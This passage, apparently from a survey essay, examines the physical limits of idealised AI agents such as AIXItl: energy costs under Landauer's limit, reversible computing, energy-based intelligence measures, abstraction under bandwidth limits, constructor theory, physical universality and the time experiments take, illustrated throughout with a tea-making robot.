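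Real chips use far more energy than the minimum. Perrier (2026), in *Watts-per-Intelligence Part II*, assumes a factor of about $10^9$, which would raise the energy needed to $3.6\times10^{24}$ joules, or about a hundredth of a second of the Sun's total output. That factor looks too high for a single bit, since current AI chips can do an entire multiplication with around a trillionth of a joule. Even with a much smaller factor, the search would need far more energy than any power station could supply.

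A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts. The energy for one AIXItl action, even at Landauer's limit, would power a brain for 5.8 million years. In the ten minutes a person takes to make tea in an unfamiliar kitchen, the brain uses about 12,000 joules, less than the 84,000 or so needed to heat a quarter of a litre of water from 20 to 100 °C. AIXItl's enormous energy use therefore comes from its method rather than from the task.

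### Computing without erasing

The calculation assumes that every operation erases a bit, but computing doesn't require erasure. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any computation reversibly. It keeps a record of every step, copies the answer, and then runs the recorded steps backwards, which clears the record without erasing any bits.

AIXItl could treat each candidate program this way, keeping only the best action so far and its estimated reward. It would then erase information only when it overwrote these with a better candidate's. If the $2^{100}$ candidates came in random order, this would happen about 70 times on average. If the action and its estimate took up 1,000 bits, the whole search would erase about 70,000 bits, and the minimum energy would fall from $3.6\times10^{15}$ joules to about $2\times10^{-16}$ joules.

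Reversible computing doesn't make the search practical. Running everything forwards and then backwards doubles the number of steps, so the supercomputer that needed 40 billion years per action would now need 80 billion. Reversible hardware also saves energy only when it runs slowly, and correcting errors caused by noise erases bits. In principle, the time AIXItl needs is a more serious obstacle than the heat.

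### Measures of intelligence that include energy

Özkural brings energy into the theory of learning. The starting point is Levin search, a method that runs all programs side by side and gives shorter ones a larger share of the resources. If the shortest correct model of some process is $H$ bits long and takes energy $E$ to run, finding it this way costs between

$$E\cdot 2^{H} \quad\text{and}\quad 2E\cdot 2^{H}.$$

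Suppose running the right model of a kettle takes a millionth of a joule. Finding a 40-bit model then takes between 1.1 and 2.2 million joules, which a one-kilowatt-hour battery can supply. Finding a 42-bit model takes at least 4.4 million joules, which is more than the battery holds.

Özkural uses Lloyd's estimate that the universe has performed at most $10^{120}$ operations. Even if testing the right model took only one operation, the search would not be guaranteed to find a model longer than about 398 bits. Learning in stages avoids this limit. Ten successive discoveries of 40 bits each would take at most about $2\times10^{13}$ operations, provided the learner can recognise each one as progress before making the next.

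Özkural also defines a complexity measure that adds the logarithm of a program's energy use to its length, so doubling the energy adds as much complexity as one extra bit of program. This resembles the speed prior, with energy in place of time. Another definition, self-contained computation, requires all the resources to be inside the computer from the start, which excludes power cords and internet connections. A tea robot that sends its hard problems to a data centre does not meet this definition, so the modeller has to count the data centre's energy too. The link between energy and computation in Özkural's results depends on each basic operation using a fixed amount of energy, which is a reasonable assumption for ordinary chips but not for reversible ones.

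*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) divides a system's power by its intelligence, defined as its weighted success over a fixed list of tasks. If the only task is making tea and two robots each succeed 90 percent of the time, one using 20 watts and the other 200, they score about 22 and 222 watts per unit of intelligence. Perrier proves a lower bound on this ratio, but the proof assumes that intelligence is at most a constant $\alpha$ times the number of irreversible operations.

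This assumption is the weak point. The reversible version of AIXItl chooses the same action as the ordinary one with about $10^{31}$ times fewer erasures, so $\alpha$ depends on how the program is written and is not a constant of nature. Perrier justifies the assumption by arguing that planning merges alternative histories and overwrites memory. Planning usually does this on today's machines, but it doesn't have to. Perrier grants that it is unclear how far the assumption holds.

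Perrier's later paper examines when learning saves more energy than it uses. It defines an algorithmic catalyst as a reusable structure that reduces the resources needed to solve a whole class of problems. For example, a solver searching over 100 yes-or-no variables might store the fact that all solutions lie in a certain set of 1,024 combinations. It can then skip the rest, which reduces the energy needed from $3.6\times10^{18}$ joules to about $3\times10^{-9}$. In Perrier's model, a solver must contain at least about $\log_2\Gamma$ bits of information about the class of problems to achieve a speed-up by a factor of $\Gamma$. Installing any of this information that the training data doesn't supply takes a minimum amount of energy.

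Suppose the tea robot spends 10,000 joules learning how people arrange kitchens. Planning a search of the cupboards then takes 5 joules instead of 50, and resetting the robot's memory afterwards takes another 5. The robot saves 40 joules per kitchen, so after 250 kitchens it has recovered the energy it spent learning. A stored list of kitchens the robot has visited would not count as a catalyst, because the list wouldn't help in a new kitchen.

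### An agent with little memory and a narrow channel

Li (2026) argues in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* that finite memory, computation and bandwidth force an agent to think in discrete symbols. Part of the argument, which Hutter also made about AIXI's camera, is that raw observations almost never repeat. Even a black-and-white camera with 100 pixels has $2^{100}$ possible images. If all were equally likely, a robot that saw ten images a second for 13 years would have a less than one in 100 billion chance of seeing any image twice. To learn what usually happens next, the robot has to group images into classes such as "the kettle is on".

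The other part uses Landauer's limit. Li argues that the complexity of a single change in the agent's internal state can be at most about

$$B \approx \frac{P_{\max}\,\Delta t}{k_B T\ln 2},$$

where $P_{\max}$ is the agent's available power and $\Delta t$ is the time for one step. An agent that has to model endlessly many situations within this limit must, according to Li, build its model from reusable discrete parts.

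The first part is a good reason to ignore irrelevant detail, though real images are far from equally likely and a learner can also generalise between images that are merely similar. The second part is much weaker. For a 20-watt agent that takes ten steps a second, $B$ is about $7\times10^{20}$ bits, or 87 billion gigabytes, per step. A limit that high doesn't force the agent to use symbols. A complex change of state also need not erase many bits, so its complexity doesn't determine how much heat it produces. Ordinary shortages of memory and data seem to explain abstraction better than thermodynamics does.

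*Living Together* (Lawrence, 2017) defines an agent's embodiment factor as its computing power divided by its communication bandwidth. A desktop computer that does 10 billion operations a second and sends a billion bits a second has a factor of about 10. For a person, Lawrence divides $10^{18}$ operations a second, an estimate of the computing needed to simulate a brain, by about 100 bits a second for speech, which gives $10^{16}$. These numbers are very rough, since the computing needed to simulate a brain may differ greatly from the computing the brain does, and Lawrence leaves out visual communication. A tea robot that can communicate with its guest only by speech also has a high factor for speech, even if its internal network is very fast.

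Lawrence uses a scene by the playwright Beau Willimon to illustrate how much a narrow channel can carry. A man comes home to find his partner, whose mother has been seriously ill, silent on the sofa. He goes to the kitchen to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle boil, she bursts into tears because she realises he knows what has happened. The sound carries almost no information by itself, but it means a great deal because each of them has a detailed model of the other.

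In later work that Genewein and colleagues discuss, Lawrence argues that this bottleneck makes people form deep models and abstractions, and that machines with fast connections may never need them. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) gives a broader version of the idea, in which limits on time, computation and communication together explain the character of human intelligence.

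Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human data do seem to reason with human abstractions, despite their fast connections. They are less sure that such models can invent new abstractions. They consider it highly improbable that a model trained on as much text as today's models, but only on pre-Newtonian science, could have arrived at general relativity. Their list of AI achievements does include faster algorithms for multiplying matrices and the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. These show that AI can find new results with existing concepts, which is a somewhat different ability from inventing new concepts.

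A narrow channel probably encourages abstraction but is not necessary for it, because any system that must predict far more data than it can store has to find general patterns, however fast the data arrive.

### Machines that make things

We can't tell from the limits on computing whether a machine can lift a kettle. In *Constructor Theory*, Deutsch (2012) proposes a theory that covers both computing and physical abilities like lifting. A task is a set of permitted starting states, each paired with one or more permitted results. A constructor is anything that can cause such a change and remain able to do it again. A task is possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately and reliably something could perform it.

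Under this definition, a tea robot with a built-in battery is not a constructor for making tea. If the battery is flat after the hundredth cup, the robot can no longer make tea, so it wasn't a constructor before that cup. By the same reasoning, it wasn't one before any earlier cup. The robot without its battery can still approximate a constructor for a different task, which starts with cold water, tea leaves and a charged battery and ends with hot tea, a battery with less charge and waste heat. Under this definition, the modeller therefore has to list every input and every by-product.

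Deutsch sorts constructions by whether they start and end with information or with physical things.

| | Ends with information | Ends with a physical state |
|---|---|---|
| **Starts with information** | Computation: choosing a cupboard | Preparation: bringing water to a requested temperature |
| **Starts with a physical state** | Measurement: reading the water's temperature | Other construction: turning water and leaves into tea |

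A universal computer can do everything in the first cell, given enough time and memory, but the other three need sensors, motors or materials. Even a perfect simulation of a boiling kettle doesn't boil any real water. For the same reason, the argument from computable physics shows that a robot's program could behave like a person, but not that the robot could have the hands it needs.

In the 1940s, before anyone knew the structure of DNA, John von Neumann studied machines that build things to understand how organisms can reproduce faithfully. He designed a programmable universal constructor that could build other machines, including copies of itself, from descriptions. It uses its program twice, once as instructions for building a new machine and once as data to copy into that machine.

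Von Neumann worked this out for a cellular automaton, and *Tests of constructor theory* (Marletto, Deutsch and Vedral, 2026) notes that his theory never went beyond such grids. The restriction matters because a signal in a grid can turn a blank cell into a machine part without steel or fuel.

Deutsch's universal constructor could perform every task that physics allows. His argument that one could exist starts from a programmable robot with humanlike hands, which could follow any instructions that human engineers can follow, including instructions for building other robots. If there were some possible task it still couldn't do, other beings might have a robot that could, and the two robots together could do both sets of tasks. Deutsch offers this only as a plausibility argument, and *Origins of Life* (2017) calls the existence of a true universal constructor an open problem. Technological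 civilisation may be the closest approximation so far, since it makes technetium and launches satellites.

Even an approximate constructor needs upkeep. *Constructor Theory of Life* (2014) argues that under laws of physics not designed for the purpose, every constructor wears out after a finite time. An accurate constructor therefore needs a stored recipe with enough information about the task to detect and correct errors. The tea robot needs a description of its own fingers as well as of tea, and a supply of spare parts.

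Deutsch also requires a constructor to signal when it has finished. Without a signal, the user might take a cake out of the oven before it is done or after it has burnt. A limit-computable agent fails this requirement because it eventually settles on an answer but doesn't signal when it has done so.

### Control over any part of the world

Janzing (2010), in *Is there a physically universal cellular automaton or Hamiltonian?*, asks what a world must be like for its inhabitants to be able to transform any part of it. Take a finite region $R$ with contents $c$, and let $e$ be the starting state of everything else. The world is physically universal if, for every reversible transformation $\pi$ of the region, some $e$ and some waiting time $t$ give

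$$\alpha_t(e,c)\big|_R = \pi(c)\quad\text{for every } c.$$

Here $\alpha_t$ applies the world's laws for $t$ steps, and $|_R$ means we look only at the region afterwards. If the region is a kitchen table, $e$ includes the robot, its program, its battery and the power station. The controller is therefore made of the same stuff as what it controls and obeys the same laws.

Being able to compute anything doesn't guarantee this kind of control. The Game of Life can run any program, but suppose one 7 by 7 region is empty and another has a single live cell at its centre. The lone cell dies at the first step, before anything outside the region can influence it, and the two regions become identical, so no machine elsewhere in the grid can turn one into a full square and the other into an empty one. Being able to write any pattern isn't enough either. In a world where every cell's contents move one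 place to the right at each step, one can put any pattern into a region by placing it further left beforehand, but the new contents can never depend on the old.

Janzing left open whether any physically universal cellular automaton exists. Schaeffer built a two-dimensional one in 2014, and *A One-Dimensional Physically Universal Cellular Automaton* (Salo and Törmä, 2015) describes one that runs on a single line of cells. Nobody has shown that our universe is physically universal.

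In such a world, AIXI's tape could not be private. The world's laws allow any transformation of any finite region, so some arrangement of the surroundings would rewrite whatever memory the robot has. Janzing describes a related conflict between protecting a system, which requires isolating it, and controlling it, which requires interacting with it. In *Does universal controllability of physical systems prohibit thermodynamic cycles?* (2017), the same idea leads to a chain of controllers, because preparing one region requires a surrounding region to act as its controller. After making tea, the robot can return the kettle to its original state, but the robot's battery has less charge. Recharging the battery restores the robot but uses up fuel somewhere else.

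Janzing also suggests a physical alternative to the universal prior. It starts with a world that is half random and half blank, like a hot region beside a cold one, and gives each arrangement the probability that the world's laws will produce it. An arrangement with a short description can still be improbable if it is hard to isolate while it forms. This prior would suit a robot better than one based on program length alone, but the paper gives no practical way to calculate it.

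### Waiting for the kettle

Physical universality and Deutsch's definition of a possible task both allow any finite waiting time. *Constructor theory of time* (2025) points out that a task does not specify how long a constructor takes to perform it. A guest cares how long the task takes, so the modeller has to add a deadline.

A faster computer shortens only the time a robot spends computing. Suppose a robot takes ten minutes to make tea, spending four minutes computing while nothing else happens and six heating, pouring and steeping. A computer a thousand times faster cuts the four minutes to about a quarter of a second, but the guest still waits six minutes. After that, a more powerful kettle would save more time than an even faster computer. Distance adds a smaller delay. If the computing happens in a data centre 3,000 kilometres away, each round trip takes at least 20 milliseconds, because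 no signal travels faster than light.

The robot can also shorten some experiments by using more materials. Suppose it wants to find out which steeping time a guest prefers, from one to eight minutes. Making the cups one after another takes 36 minutes of steeping. Making all eight together takes eight minutes, but needs eight cups and eight servings of tea at once. More materials cannot reduce the time any further, because one of the cups has to steep for eight minutes.

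A simulation could replace the experiment if the robot knew the chemistry of the tea and the guest's taste precisely enough, but then it would have little reason to run one. Genewein and colleagues argue more generally that an AI system doing scientific research can propose new physical laws or biological mechanisms at digital speed, but has to test them against chemical reactions, organisms and weather that it can't simulate precisely enough. They call this the "Embodied Bottleneck". It also slows AI systems that improve their own hardware, because somebody has to build and test each new chip.

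Better reasoning can still save a lot of time by reducing the number of experiments. A robot that knows most people like tea steeped for three to five minutes can make three cups instead of eight and finish in five minutes. It could also ask the guest how long to steep the tea.
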